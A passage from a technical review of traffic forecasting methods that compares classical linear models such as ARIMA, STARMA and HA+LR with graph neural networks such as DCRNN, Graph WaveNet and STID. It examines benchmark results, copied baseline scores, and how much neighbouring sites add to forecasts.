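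3. The encoder's final state becomes the starting state of a decoder with the same structure.
4. The decoder predicts the next row, takes its own prediction as the next input, and repeats this until it has twelve rows.

DCRNN therefore iterates its forecasts. Li and colleagues use scheduled sampling to prepare the decoder for working from its own predictions. In training step $i$, the decoder receives the true previous value with probability $\tau/(\tau + e^{i/\tau})$, where $\tau = 3000$, and its own prediction otherwise. This probability starts near one and falls to one half after about 24,000 steps. Scheduled sampling helped most at long horizons. A version that received its own predictions from the very start did much worse, probably because early predictions are too poor to learn from.

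Shi and Yeung point out that scheduled sampling moves gradually from fitting one-step errors to fitting multi-step ones. The original method doesn't fully fit multi-step errors, because it treats the predictions it feeds back as constants and ignores how changing the parameters would alter them.

### What STGCN, Graph WaveNet and AGCRN changed

*Spatio-Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks* (Yu, Yin and Zhu, 2017) replaced the recurrence with convolutions over time. Its network, STGCN, has two blocks, each with a graph convolution between two temporal convolutions. Each temporal convolution uses a filter with three weights, which shortens its input by two readings. The four of them reduce a window of twelve readings to four, and a final layer turns those into one prediction. STGCN trains faster than DCRNN, but it minimises only the squared error one step ahead. It makes longer forecasts by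 feeding its predictions back in as inputs, although it isn't trained on inputs that contain its own errors.

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Graph WaveNet for Deep Spatial-Temporal Graph Modeling*, used dilated convolutions and an output layer that returns forecasts for all twelve horizons at once, so the model doesn't have to iterate. They trained it by minimising the MAE over all of them. These are direct forecasts, but the horizons share almost all of their parameters.

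Their other change was to learn part of the graph. Each site gets two short lists of learned numbers, one for its role as a source of influence and one for its role as a target. With these lists as the rows of $E_1$ and $E_2$, the learned weight matrix is

$$\tilde W_{\text{learned}} = \text{softmax}\left(\text{ReLU}(E_1E_2^\top)\right).$$

The product gives every pair of sites a score, ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and softmax turns each row into positive weights that sum to 1. If each list has ten numbers, the matrix for METR-LA requires 4,140 parameters instead of 42,849. Graph WaveNet can use the learned matrix alongside the road graph or on its own.

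Wu and colleagues use ReLU to eliminate weak connections, but softmax still gives those connections some weight. It raises $e$ to the power of each score before dividing by the row's total, so a score of zero counts as $e^0 = 1$. If one of METR-LA's 207 sites has a score of 5 and all the others have zero, that site gets 42% of the weight and the other 206 share 58%. The learned graph can therefore contain something close to a citywide average. It also has an entry for every pair of sites, while the road graph has 1,515 links.

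AGCRN, introduced in *Adaptive Graph Convolutional Recurrent Network for Traffic Forecasting* (Bai, Yao and colleagues, 2020), returns to the GRU but lets the parameters vary between sites. Each site has an embedding of about ten numbers, which serve as weights for mixing the same number of shared parameter sets. For example, with two STAR models, one might have coefficients of 0.6 on a site's own past and 0.3 on its neighbours', and the other 0.8 and 0.1. A site with the embedding (1, 0) uses the first model, and a site with (0.5, 0.5) uses coefficients of 0.7 and 0.2. This is a compromise between STARMA, in which all sites share the same coefficients, and GSTAR, in which each site has its own.

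For 307 detectors, AGCRN with ten-number embeddings has 748,810 parameters. Each of its ten shared sets contains about 74,500, so a separate set for every detector would require about 23 million. AGCRN also calculates its graph from the embeddings, so it needs no road map. Bai and colleagues found that site-specific parameters improved forecasts half an hour or more ahead but slightly worsened the shortest ones.

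### STARMA is a graph convolution without the nonlinearity

Suppose each site's features are its last $p$ readings, and a diffusion convolution turns them directly into a forecast. Writing $P$ for $D_O^{-1}W$ and leaving out the reverse direction, the layer computes

$$\hat y_t = a\left(\sum_{k=1}^{p}\sum_{\ell=0}^{K-1}\theta_{k\ell}\,P^{\ell}\,y_{t-k}\right).$$

Without the function $a$, this is the autoregressive part of STARMA, with the power $P^\ell$ in place of the ring matrix $W^{(\ell)}$. The networks in *Space-Time Graph Neural Networks* (Hadou, Kanatsoulis and Ribeiro, 2021) also apply linear filters over time and the graph, then a nonlinear function to each number.

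Adding layers doesn't help if they are all linear. Applying $1 + 0.5P$ and then $0.6 + 0.3P$, for example, gives $0.6 + 0.6P + 0.15P^2$, which is another weighted sum of powers of $P$. Temporal convolutions are also weighted sums of past values, so adding them keeps the model linear. A GRU becomes linear only if its gates are constant as well, because a gate that depends on the data multiplies one function of the readings by another.

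Powers of $P$ aren't quite the same as rings, because a random walk can return to where it started. *Time-varying STARMA models by wavelets* (2023) defines a separate matrix for each ring, with zeros on the diagonal, so a site never counts as its own neighbour. In the line of three detectors with links in both directions, the second ring around site 3 contains only site 1, which is 4 mph above normal. A two-step walk from site 3 is equally likely to end at site 1 or back at site 3, so $P^2$ gives an average of 2 mph.

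Isufi, Loukas and colleagues (2018), in *Forecasting Time Series with VARMA Recursions on Graphs*, develop a fully linear model of this type with moving-average terms. It uses powers of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that compares each site with its neighbours. They show that a change of coordinates splits the model into separate ARMA models, one for each spatial pattern on the graph.

The same thing happens in the STAR example, which has an own coefficient of 0.6 and a neighbour coefficient of 0.3. Its three patterns are

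- all three sites equally above normal, which shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step,
- sites 1 and 3 equally far from normal in opposite directions, with a factor of 0.6,
- neighbouring sites in opposite directions, with a factor of 0.3.

Broad patterns therefore outlast local ones, the property that Gneiting's covariance function adds to kriging.

### What is new

Compared with STARMA, neural forecasters most clearly add nonlinearity. Suppose the speed at a downstream detector has fallen $d$ mph below normal, and a network forecasts a fall of $0.3d + 0.5\max(0, d-15)$ at the next detector upstream. A 10 mph drop then lowers the forecast by 3 mph and a 20 mph drop lowers it by 8.5 mph, which no linear model could do. Wang and Andrews go less far, adding a neural-network component to an otherwise linear STAR model.

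Neural networks can share parameters across sites, as STARMA does but ARIMA and GSTAR do not. In STARMA this sharing keeps the model small, while in a neural network it makes a much more complex model feasible.

Learned neighbours also have a precedent in the LASSO estimates of $W$, but networks go further when they let the weights change with the readings. Cini and colleagues describe graph layers that calculate the weight of each link from the current features of the two sites it joins. A downstream detector could then get more weight when traffic is heavy. In their tests, these layers usually did better than layers with fixed link weights. Attention, the mechanism behind transformers, calculates its weights in a similar way.

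Extra inputs such as rain, the number of lanes or the time of day are more columns in $X$. Universal kriging and ARIMA with regression terms can also use such variables, but the analyst has to specify the form of their effect. If rain slows traffic more during rush hour than at night, the analyst has to add a term for that combination to a regression, whereas a network can learn it from the data.

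### STID: labels instead of a graph

Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial-Temporal Identity*, asked which parts of these networks are necessary. They noticed that two detectors can record almost the same traffic for an hour and then diverge in the next. A global model given only the last hour of data can't distinguish the two detectors, just as a plain ARIMA model can't distinguish times of day.

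Their model, STID, adds labels that solve both problems. It has no graph and no recurrent or convolutional layers.

1. One layer turns a site's last twelve readings into 32 numbers.
2. STID attaches three learned labels of 32 numbers each, one for the site, one for the time of day (288 versions) and one for the day of the week (seven versions).
3. Three simple layers process the resulting 128 numbers. Each adds a nonlinear correction to its input.
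4. A final layer returns all twelve forecasts at once, and training minimises their MAE.

All sites share the same layers, but each has its own label, an embedding like those that Cini and colleagues added to recurrent networks. The labels start as random numbers, and training adjusts them along with the other parameters.

A site label can make shared layers respond differently at different sites, even though in the first layer after the labels join it only adds a constant $b_i$ to each unit's input. In a linear model, that constant would shift a site's forecasts up or down without changing their response to new readings. With ReLU, the unit computes $\max(0, x + b_i)$. If $x$ ranges from −20 to 20, the unit passes on every change in $x$ at a site where $b_i = 30$, but always returns zero at a site where $b_i = -30$. The labels can therefore switch parts of the network on and off, which changes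 a site's coefficients as well as its average.

In Shao and colleagues' tests, STID matched or beat the graph networks at most horizons. It also trained much faster. On PEMS07, a set of traffic counts from 883 detectors, one pass through the training data took 14 seconds, compared with 511 for DCRNN. When they removed the labels one at a time on PEMS04, losing the site label reduced accuracy the most.

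STID's input contains no current readings from other sites, so an accident at the next detector can't affect a site's forecast until the congestion reaches that site. If STID still forecasts as well as a graph network, either such events have little effect on the average error or the graph network makes poor use of them.

### Which designs lead now

DCRNN, STGCN, Graph WaveNet and AGCRN appeared between 2017 and 2020 and are still used as baselines. *Embedding spatial context in urban traffic forecasting with contrastive pre-training* (2025) describes Graph WaveNet as a ubiquitous baseline. No single design has clearly replaced these models. *An Overview of Spatiotemporal Network Forecasting* (Yang, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) emphasises transformers as general-purpose architectures and treats pretrained models as a separate development.

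Newer traffic models often keep the learned graph and the site embeddings but are designed to reduce computation and overfitting. A learned graph for $N$ detectors has $N^2$ entries, which becomes impractical when $N$ reaches many thousands. RAGC, the model in *Efficient Traffic Forecasting on Large-Scale Road Network by Regularized Adaptive Graph Convolution* (2025), reorganises the calculation so that the amount of computation grows in proportion to $N$. It also regularises the embeddings, which make up a large share of the parameters in such models. RAGC had lower errors than earlier methods on four large data sets.

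Simpler designs are competitive too. Cini and colleagues compared networks that mix sites at every time step, as DCRNN does, with networks that summarise each site's window before using the graph. The second kind did as well or better, and it needs less computation because its graph layers run once per window instead of twelve times. With two graph layers on METR-LA, it passes 3,030 messages along the links per window instead of 36,360. Site embeddings improved nearly all the networks of both kinds that they tested on real data. The study used five data sets and mostly recurrent designs, so it doesn't show how transformers would compare.

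### The assumptions that remain

Neural networks need far more data than STARMA or kriging. The table compares parameter counts for PEMS04, which has about 3.1 million training readings. The counts for DCRNN, STGCN and AGCRN come from Bai and colleagues, and STID's follows from its layer sizes.

| Model | Parameters | Training readings per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| STAR, one lag and one ring | 2 | 1,600,000 |
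| Kriging, Gneiting's covariance plus noise | 7, plus the mean function | 450,000 |
| GSTAR, one lag and one ring | 614 | 5,100 |
| STID | about 120,000 | 26 |
| DCRNN | 149,057 | 21 |
| STGCN | 211,596 | 15 |
| AGCRN | 748,810 | 4 |

These ratios are only a rough guide. Readings five minutes apart repeat much of the same information, so they contain less of it than the same number of independent readings would. On the other hand, early stopping keeps a network from using all of its parameters freely. But the COVID-19 hospital record used to test GNAR has only about 63,000 readings, less than half the number of parameters in DCRNN.

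Kriging, by contrast, copes better with small data sets than with large ones. Li and colleagues also consider Gaussian processes unsuitable for forecasts an hour ahead because the variance accumulates and becomes extremely large, but the forecast variance of a stationary process cannot exceed the variance of the process itself.

Networks also rely on the test period resembling the training period. PEMS04 runs from 1 January to 28 February 2018, and a 60% training split ends on 5 February. STID therefore learns its label for Mondays from five full Mondays, two of which were public holidays (New Year's Day and Martin Luther King Jr. Day). The training data contains no summer traffic. The labels also stay fixed after training, so they can't follow a gradual change in the daily pattern as seasonal differencing can.

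The set of sites is usually fixed as well, since STID and AGCRN have no embedding for a new detector. Alippi and colleagues suggest keeping the shared parameters and fitting only the new site's embedding (32 numbers in STID), but this still requires some history from the detector. DCRNN has no embeddings, so it can forecast for a new detector as soon as that detector's road distances and recent readings are available.

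Most of these networks also need a table with no missing readings. Bai and colleagues filled gaps by linear interpolation, which draws a straight line between the readings on either side. If a gap covers the end of an input window, the filled-in values depend on a reading taken after the forecast is due, which a live system wouldn't have. Kriging and GNAR can leave missing readings out.

A network trained on MAE doesn't measure the uncertainty of its forecasts, but one trained on the quantile loss can. For the 90th percentile, this loss multiplies the absolute error by 0.9 when the forecast is too low and by 0.1 when it is too high. For the 50th percentile, both weights are 0.5, so the loss is half the absolute error. A network with extra outputs for the 5th and 95th percentiles therefore gives a 90% interval for each detector. It still doesn't show how likely several detectors are to be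 slow at once, which matters for the travel time along a whole route. Kriging does, through the covariances between its forecast errors.

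## How strong are classical baselines when they are fitted with care?

The case against ARIMA in traffic forecasting rests on a few published scores. The best known are from Li and colleagues, who compared models on METR-LA. ARIMA's mean absolute errors were 3.99, 5.15 and 6.90 mph at fifteen, thirty and sixty minutes ahead, while DCRNN's were 2.77, 3.15 and 3.60 mph.

The ARIMA model behind these scores has orders (3,0,1) and no seasonal term, so it doesn't use the time of day. Even the historical average had a lower mean absolute error than ARIMA at thirty minutes and an hour, and a lower root mean squared error (7.80 mph) at all three horizons. A linear model that combined recent readings with the time of the week would probably have beaten both, but Li and colleagues didn't include one.

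### Copied scores

Researchers often copy baseline scores from earlier papers that used the same data set. This saves computing time, but it also preserves weak baselines.

On PEMS04, which contains traffic counts from 307 detectors, the usually reported ARIMA error is 33.73 vehicles per five minutes, averaged over the next twelve steps. *Spatial-Temporal Graph ODE Networks for Traffic Flow Forecasting* (2021), which introduced the graph network STGODE, gives this figure but not the ARIMA model's orders. *Continuously Evolving Graph Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Traffic Forecasting* (2024) has identical ARIMA scores for PEMS03, PEMS04, PEMS07 and PEMS08. *Graph-based Multi-ODE Neural Networks for Spatio-Temporal Traffic Forecasting* (2023) also has the corresponding percentage error for PEMS04, 24.18%. Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues (2026) also reprint 33.73 in *Time Series Foundation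 Models as Strong Baselines in Transportation Forecasting*, with an asterisk to show that they copied it.

Some details change from one paper to the next. On PeMSD7(M), a dataset of speeds from 228 detectors, ARIMA's percentage error is 10.38% in the 2021 paper and 15.38% in the 2024 one, although the other two error measures are identical. *Fast Temporal Wavelet Graph Neural Networks* (2023) lists baselines very similar to Li and colleagues', but it gives the orders (3,0,1) for the vector autoregression (VAR) and none for ARIMA. Those orders describe an ARIMA model, and Li and colleagues' VAR had three lags.

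Reported errors for the historical average are no more consistent. On PEMS04, Bai and colleagues report an error of 38.03, while Rodrigues (2022) reports 26.26 in *On the importance of stationarity, strong baselines and benchmarks in transport prediction*. Bai and colleagues say they average over the same time slot on previous days, while Rodrigues averages over the same time of the week. Mixing weekdays with weekends would raise the error, but perhaps not by 45%. Rodrigues also found, without naming the papers, that some "historical average" baselines were really the mean of the last few readings and some "ARIMA" baselines were only AR(1) models.

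How good ARIMA looks depends on which figure is used for the historical average, a forecast that ignores current traffic. ARIMA's error of 33.73 seems respectable compared with 38.03, but it is 28% higher than 26.26.

Other researchers have stopped testing ARIMA. *Meta Attentive Graph Convolutional Recurrent Network for Traffic Forecasting* (2023) leaves out ARIMA and VAR on the grounds that their performance "largely lags behind" that of deep models. In *DynaSTy*, Banerji and Berger-Wolf (2026) omit ARIMA and its seasonal version partly because of poor results reported in two earlier papers, one of them by Li and colleagues. *Eliminating Propagation Delay* (2026) also describes ARIMA as performing poorly.

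The STGODE paper gives the usual explanation for why ARIMA does badly, which is that it ignores neighbouring sites. If that were the main reason, any other linear model that ignores neighbours should do about as badly.

### The weekly profile plus a regression

Rodrigues tested such a model, which he calls HA+LR, for "historical average plus linear regression". It works in three steps.

1. Average the training data at each site for each time of the week. With five-minute data this gives a weekly profile of 2,016 values.
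2. Subtract the profile from the readings, and use linear regression to predict the remainder from its own recent values (the last twelve on PeMSD7(M), for example).
3. Add the profile's value for the target time back to the prediction.

HA+LR uses the same idea as ARIMA with Fourier terms, but its pattern covers the whole week and can follow sharp changes such as the start of the rush hour. It takes seconds to compute and has almost no settings to tune.

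Rodrigues searched leading journals and conferences for recent papers with public code and data, and found eight, which used nine data sets. He re-ran each paper's proposed network, applied HA+LR to the same test data, and copied most of the other baseline scores. The table gives mean absolute errors in each data set's own units, at the longest horizon he reports. The Citi Bike and PEMS04 rows are averages over twelve steps, and the Seattle row gives root mean squared errors.

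| Data set | Horizon | Proposed network | Historical average | HA+LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PeMSD7(M), speeds | 45 min | 3.57 | 3.90 | 3.45 |
| Urban1, South Korea, speeds | 60 min | 2.99 | 3.18 | 3.13 |
| Citi Bike, New York, pickups and dropoffs | 12 half-hours | 1.740 | 1.726 | 1.738 |
| PEMS04, counts | 12 steps of 5 min | 19.21 | 26.26 | 20.03 |
| SZ-taxi, Shenzhen, speeds | 60 min | 4.67 | 4.63 | 3.55 |
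| METR-LA, speeds | 60 min | 3.60 | 4.19 | 4.02 |
| PEMS-BAY, speeds | 60 min | 2.07 | 2.58 | 2.22 |
| New York bike flows | 3 hours | 6.99 | 5.97 | 5.56 |
| Seattle, speeds | 5 min | 4.42 | 9.82 | 3.95 |

HA+LR had a lower error than the proposed network on five of the nine data sets, although the two were practically tied on Citi Bike. On three of them, even the historical average did better than the network. The Shenzhen result needs some caution because the published code for that network didn't reproduce the scores in its paper, so Rodrigues used the scores he got from the code.

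The longest horizon suits HA+LR, because forecasts that far ahead depend less on the latest readings and more on the weekly profile. At fifteen minutes on PeMSD7(M), the network's error was 2.25 mph and HA+LR's was 2.48 mph. The network was also ahead at one hour on the New York bike flows. If the table showed the shortest horizons instead, HA+LR would lead on only three data sets.

METR-LA shows the same pattern. HA+LR's errors were 3.28, 3.68 and 4.02 mph at fifteen, thirty and sixty minutes, closing 58%, 74% and 87% of the gap between Li and colleagues' ARIMA and DCRNN. DCRNN was still clearly more accurate at every horizon, so the original conclusion that it outperformed the linear methods holds. At an hour, though, its error was about 10% lower than that of HA+LR, a sensible linear model, compared with 48% lower than ARIMA's.

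HA+LR's most striking result is on PEMS04, where its error of 20.03 was only 4% higher than the 19.21 of STG-NCDE, the best network listed. STG-NCDE uses differential equations to model traffic in continuous time. The copied ARIMA score of 33.73 is 14.52 higher than STG-NCDE's, and HA+LR removes 13.70 of that difference, or about 94%. HA+LR also did better than STGODE, whose error was 20.84. Since HA+LR uses no data from neighbouring detectors, ignoring neighbours can't be the main reason for ARIMA's 33.73.

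Average errors like these include many ordinary hours, when the weekly profile already forecasts well. Rodrigues argues that researchers should put more weight on incidents, special events and extreme weather. HA+LR would probably look weaker on such a test, because the profile would help it much less.

### The choice of error measure

HA+LR fits its regression by least squares, while DCRNN minimises mean absolute error, so scoring both by mean absolute error favours DCRNN.

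At all three horizons on PEMS-BAY, DCRNN had the lower mean absolute error but HA+LR had the lower root mean squared error. At one hour, the root mean squared error was 4.45 mph for HA+LR and 4.74 mph for DCRNN. On METR-LA, HA+LR also had the lower root mean squared error at one hour, 7.32 mph against 7.59 mph, but DCRNN did better at shorter horizons.

The choice matters most for speeds, because the risk of a jam pulls the mean forecast well below the median. On PEMS04, which contains counts, STG-NCDE performed better on both measures.

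A linear regression fitted by minimizing absolute errors would probably have a lower mean absolute error on the speed data, but Rodrigues didn't try one.

### Refitted autoregressions on six traffic data sets

Martin and colleagues published their audit in August 2026. Their traffic baseline, AR(12), is the set of twelve-lag ridge regressions described earlier, with and without Fourier terms for the time of day. They took the scores for established networks from BasicTS+, a 2024 benchmark that runs many forecasting networks under one protocol.

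The table compares their regressions with two of those networks, Graph WaveNet and the graph-free STID. All figures are mean absolute errors averaged over twelve steps, in mph for METR-LA and PEMS-BAY and in vehicles per five minutes for the rest. The first column contains the older ARIMA scores, which are approximate for METR-LA and PEMS-BAY because Li and colleagues reported only three horizons, and the others have to be estimated by interpolating between those three and extrapolating to earlier steps.

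| Data set | Published ARIMA | AR(12) | AR(12) + Fourier | Graph WaveNet | STID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | about 5.2 | 4.10 | 3.75 | 3.03 | 3.12 |
| PEMS-BAY | about 2.3 | 2.25 | 2.07 | 1.59 | 1.56 |
| PEMS03 | 35.41 | 21.60 | 17.08 | 14.59 | 15.33 |
| PEMS04 | 33.73 | 27.79 | 22.01 | 18.80 | 18.35 |
| PEMS07 | 38.17 | 31.54 | 24.52 | 20.44 | 19.61 |
| PEMS08 | 31.09 | 22.42 | 17.90 | 14.67 | 14.21 |

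The published ARIMA errors are high even for models that don't use the time of day. On the four sets of counts, they are 21% to 64% higher than those of the plain AR(12). *SIMBAD* (2026) independently supports the lower figures. It reports errors of 20.72, 28.34, 30.66 and 22.44 on the same four data sets for a linear forecaster called DLinear, each within about 4% of the AR(12)'s. The original ARIMA models may have used too few past readings or lost accuracy by forecasting iteratively, but it's impossible to tell without knowing their orders.

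Adding the time of day reduced the AR(12)'s error by 20% to 22% on the counts and by 8% to 9% on the speeds. One likely reason for the difference is that counts rise and fall every day, while speeds stay near the limit unless there is a jam. The Fourier terms add the same amount at a given time each day, so they can represent an average slowdown at 8:00 but not whether a jam forms today.

The networks still lead on all six data sets. Compared with AR(12) with Fourier terms, Graph WaveNet's error is about 15% lower on PEMS03 and PEMS04, 17% to 19% lower on PEMS07, PEMS08 and METR-LA, and 23% lower on PEMS-BAY. These gaps are too consistent to be chance results of one test period.

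Some of the lead comes from nonlinearity and shared parameters. Martin and colleagues trained a small LSTM with a hidden state of eight numbers and the time of day as an input, but no data from neighbours. Its error was lower than that of AR(12) with Fourier terms by 4% to 7% on the counts, 10% on METR-LA and 16% on PEMS-BAY. The larger gains on the speed data suggest that a linear model handles jams less well than daily changes in volume. STID uses no current readings from neighbours and does about as well as Graph WaveNet, so the graph can't account for the whole lead.

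Like HA+LR, the regressions are also at a disadvantage because ridge regression minimises squared error, while the table reports absolute error. The audit doesn't show how much of the gap this explains.

### Cases, deliveries and page views

Martin and colleagues also fitted ARIMA models to three smaller benchmarks. Chickenpox contains weekly cases in 20 regions over 522 weeks, PedalMe contains weekly deliveries in 15 areas over 36 weeks, and WikiMaths contains the daily page views described earlier. They forecast one step ahead over the last tenth of each record.

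The next table gives mean squared errors, which make differences look larger than mean absolute errors would. Like DCRNN, GConvGRU is a recurrent network with graph convolutions in its gates. TDE-GNN is a graph network based on differential equations. The ARIMA models for WikiMaths include a seven-day season.

| Model | Chickenpox | PedalMe | WikiMaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.827 | 1.676 | 0.479 |
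| ARIMA + Fourier | 0.728 | 1.556 | 0.470 |
| LSTM, no neighbours | 0.825 | 1.405 | 0.504 |
| GConvGRU | 0.779 | 1.372 | 0.443 |
| Graph WaveNet | 0.799 | 1.424 | 0.431 |
| TDE-GNN | 0.782 | 0.714 | 0.565 |

On Chickenpox, ARIMA with Fourier terms for the yearly cycle had the lowest error in the table, 7% below GConvGRU's. The networks' scores varied by only about 0.01 to 0.02 between training runs, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the gap. But the comparison isn't quite even, because TDE-GNN was the only network that also received seasonal information. Without the Fourier terms, ARIMA's error was 6% above GConvGRU's, so knowing the time of year seems to matter more on this data set than the choice between ARIMA and a graph network. These scores are for week-to-week changes in cases, but ARIMA with Fourier terms also had the lowest error on the original counts.

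On WikiMaths, the better ARIMA model had an error 9% higher than Graph WaveNet's but lower than those of the LSTM and TDE-GNN. Adding Fourier terms made little difference because the eight-day input window already covers a full week.

ARIMA clearly loses only on PedalMe, where its error is more than twice TDE-GNN's. It estimates its coefficients for each area from about 32 weekly values, and the test covers only the last three or four weeks. A data set this small provides little evidence about any of the methods. The other networks' errors were also about twice TDE-GNN's, so ARIMA's failure to use data from neighbouring areas doesn't fully explain its poor result.

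### Why the two studies close different shares of the gap

HA+LR came within 4% of the best network on PEMS04. In the audit, AR(12) with Fourier terms had an error 17% above Graph WaveNet's and 20% above STID's on the same data. Both studies train on the first 60% of the record, test on the last 20%, and average the error over twelve steps. The results differ mainly because HA+LR is a better baseline and Rodrigues compared it with weaker scores for the networks.

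HA+LR's main advantage is probably that it uses the day of the week. Suppose a detector usually counts 300 vehicles at both 9:00 and 10:00 on weekdays, and 160 at weekends. A model that uses only the time of day averages over all seven days, which gives 260 for both hours. On a Saturday at 9:00 the count is 160, 100 below average. If the regression carries 80% of that deviation forward to 10:00, the forecast is 180, which is 20 too high. On a weekday the forecast is 292, which is 8 too low. With a weekly profile, the deviations are zero and both forecasts are exactly right.

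Martin and colleagues left the day of the week out of their regressions because their own networks received only the time of day. This was reasonable for comparing those models, but it makes the regressions weaker than they could be, and STID does use the day of the week. The smoothness of the Fourier terms is a less likely explanation for the difference, because a separate coefficient for each 15-minute slot gave similar results.

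Rodrigues also included the validation period in the profile, so on PEMS04 he averaged over 47 days instead of 35. That gives six or seven readings for each time of the week instead of about five, which makes the profile less noisy. He also treated holidays as Sundays. The PEMS04 test period, 17 to 28 February 2018, includes Presidents' Day. If he counted it as a holiday, HA+LR had an advantage on one of the twelve test days over any model that treated it as a normal Monday.

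The results on the speed data are similar. If we fill in the horizons that Rodrigues doesn't report, HA+LR's error over twelve steps averages roughly 3.6 mph on METR-LA and 1.8 mph on PEMS-BAY, compared with 3.75 and 2.07 for AR(12) with Fourier terms. Graph WaveNet's errors, 3.03 and 1.59, are still well below both.

The networks' scores also differ. Many of those in Rodrigues's PEMS04 table were copied, as the ARIMA score was. Graph WaveNet's error is 24.89 in that table but 18.80 in BasicTS+, and DCRNN's is 21.22 in the table but 19.66 in BasicTS+. HA+LR beats 14 of the 17 neural networks in Rodrigues's table but none of the seven BasicTS+ networks that Martin and colleagues list, whose errors range from 18.32 to 19.66. Scores from different software may not be perfectly comparable, but a change this large means that old network scores can be as misleading as old ARIMA scores.

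The share of the gap that a baseline closes also depends on where the gap starts and ends. A very poor starting score makes any improvement seem to close nearly all of the gap. The next table shows how much of the same four PEMS04 gaps each baseline closes.

| Gap on PEMS04 | HA+LR closes | AR(12) + Fourier closes |
|---|---|---|
| Copied ARIMA (33.73) to STG-NCDE (19.21) | 94% | 81% |
| Copied ARIMA (33.73) to STID (18.35) | 89% | 76% |
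| Plain AR(12) (27.79) to STG-NCDE (19.21) | 90% | 67% |
| Plain AR(12) (27.79) to STID (18.35) | 82% | 61% |

HA+LR closes 13 to 23 percentage points more of each gap than AR(12) with Fourier terms does. The last row is the most informative because its gap runs from a properly fitted autoregression to a strong network. In that row, time-of-week information and a linear regression account for about four fifths of the improvement. The remaining fifth is still a 9% difference in error between HA+LR and STID.

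A linear model may be able to do better than HA+LR. Neither study combined a weekly profile with a separate regression for each horizon, fitted to minimize absolute error. Neither tried STARMA or GSTAR on the deviations from the profile, although Rodrigues suggests using a vector autoregression (VAR) this way. The VAR in his PEMS04 table has an error of 24.54, but he copied that score too, from Bai and colleagues, who don't mention removing a daily or weekly pattern first.

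## How much does information from neighbours add?

A graph network can beat ARIMA by modelling each site's own past better, for example with nonlinear functions, or by using readings from other sites. A benchmark score combines the two gains. The best networks still beat carefully fitted linear models on all six traffic data sets, but that result alone doesn't show how much the neighbours contributed.

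### The most a neighbour can add

Suppose a site follows

$$y_t = 0.5\,y_{t-1} + 0.3\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $x$ is the reading at a neighbouring site. Both $x$ and $\varepsilon$ are white noise with variance 1, so nobody can predict either from earlier values. A forecaster who has only the site's own past can predict the first term. The other two terms are unpredictable from that past, and their combined variance is $0.3^2 + 1 = 1.09$. A forecaster who also has the neighbour's reading can predict the second term, which leaves an error variance of 1.00. Even a perfect spatial model therefore reduces the squared error by only 8%, and the root mean squared error by 4%.

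A weak baseline would make the spatial model look much better. The variance of $y$ is 1.45, so the perfect model reduces the squared error by 31% compared with always forecasting the mean. The site's own past accounts for four fifths of that reduction.

In this example, the neighbour also helps less at longer horizons. Including it reduces the two-step-ahead error variance from 1.36 to 1.34, or less than 2%. The neighbour's next reading would matter more to this forecast than its current one, but it isn't available yet.

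### Partial spatial correlation

Ordinary correlations between sites exaggerate how much neighbours can add to a forecast. In the kriging example, site B's reading was correlated with site A's next value but received no weight in the forecast, because A's latest reading already contained the same information.

Martin and colleagues removed this overlap in their 2026 audit with a measure called partial spatial correlation. For each site and each lag $\tau$, they

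1. add up the neighbours' readings from $\tau$ steps ago, weighted by the graph,
2. regress the site's current reading on its own reading from $\tau$ steps ago and keep the remainder,
3. regress the neighbours' weighted sum on that same own reading and keep the remainder,
4. calculate the correlation between the two remainders.

In the example above, the partial spatial correlation at lag 1 is $0.3/\sqrt{1.09} \approx 0.29$. Its square is 0.08, the same 8% by which the neighbour reduces the squared error. In the kriging example, the partial correlation is zero. A partial correlation of 0.1 would mean a 1% reduction in squared error.

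In all nine benchmarks that Martin and colleagues examined, sites correlated more strongly with their own past than with their neighbours' past. The six traffic data sets also had a small partial spatial correlation that persisted over many lags. In the Chickenpox data, weekly case numbers had a visible partial spatial correlation at lags of up to twelve weeks, but the correlation was weak in the week-to-week changes, which is the version a popular software library distributes.

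The partial correlation can miss some neighbour effects because it is linear and covers only sites that the given graph links directly. If jams spread only once speeds fall below 30 mph, or spread along a link missing from the graph, the partial correlation will understate what neighbours could add.

The partial correlation can also overstate the value of neighbours, because it controls for just one of the site's own readings. A forecasting model usually uses twelve, and often the time of day as well. Suppose the rush hour always starts 20 minutes earlier at one detector than at the next. The first detector's reading then helps to reveal the time of day, so the partial correlation is positive even if no traffic passes between them. Some of the persistent signal in the traffic data could come from daily cycles like this.

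### A simulation with a known ceiling

Nobody knows the best possible error on real data. Martin and colleagues therefore simulated 50 sites, each with three neighbours, for 500 steps:

$$y_{t,i} = a_i\,y_{t-1,i} + \lambda\sum_j W_{ij}\,y_{t-p,j} + \varepsilon_{t,i}.$$

From this equation they calculated the lowest error any forecast could achieve and the lowest achievable from a site's own last twelve values alone. The difference is the ceiling, the most that a graph can reduce the error. They then scored each network by how much it improved on a fitted ARIMA, as a percentage of the ceiling. In the two-site example, the ceiling is 0.09, so a network with an error variance of 1.045 would score 50% against an ARIMA at 1.09. A network can score above 100% because the fitted ARIMA does slightly worse than the best forecast from a site's own past.

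Three changes made the task harder, with ten settings for each. The range of the own coefficients $a_i$ widened from 0.38–0.62 to 0.2–0.8. The weights on the three neighbours went from equal thirds to 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The delay $p$ before a neighbour has any effect rose from one step to ten. The table shows average scores over the ten settings. T-GCN is a recurrent graph network of the same type as DCRNN and GConvGRU.

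| Network | Sites differ | Weights uneven | Effect delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-GCN | 61% | 72% | −133% |
| T-GCN with site-specific scaling | 90% | 75% | −134% |
| T-GCN with separate own input | 83% | 84% | 84% |
| DCRNN | 75% | 66% | 82% |
| GConvGRU | 81% | 82% | 77% |
| AGCRN | −6% | −2% | −21% |

As the sites grew more different, T-GCN's score fell from 88% to a low of 32%. It applies the same coefficients everywhere, which suits a site with $a_i = 0.5$ better than one with 0.2 or 0.8. Adding two numbers per site, to rescale and shift the network's summary of that site before the final layer, raised the average score from 61% to 90%. This helped little when neighbours had uneven weights, probably because the network has already mixed the neighbours together before it applies the two numbers.

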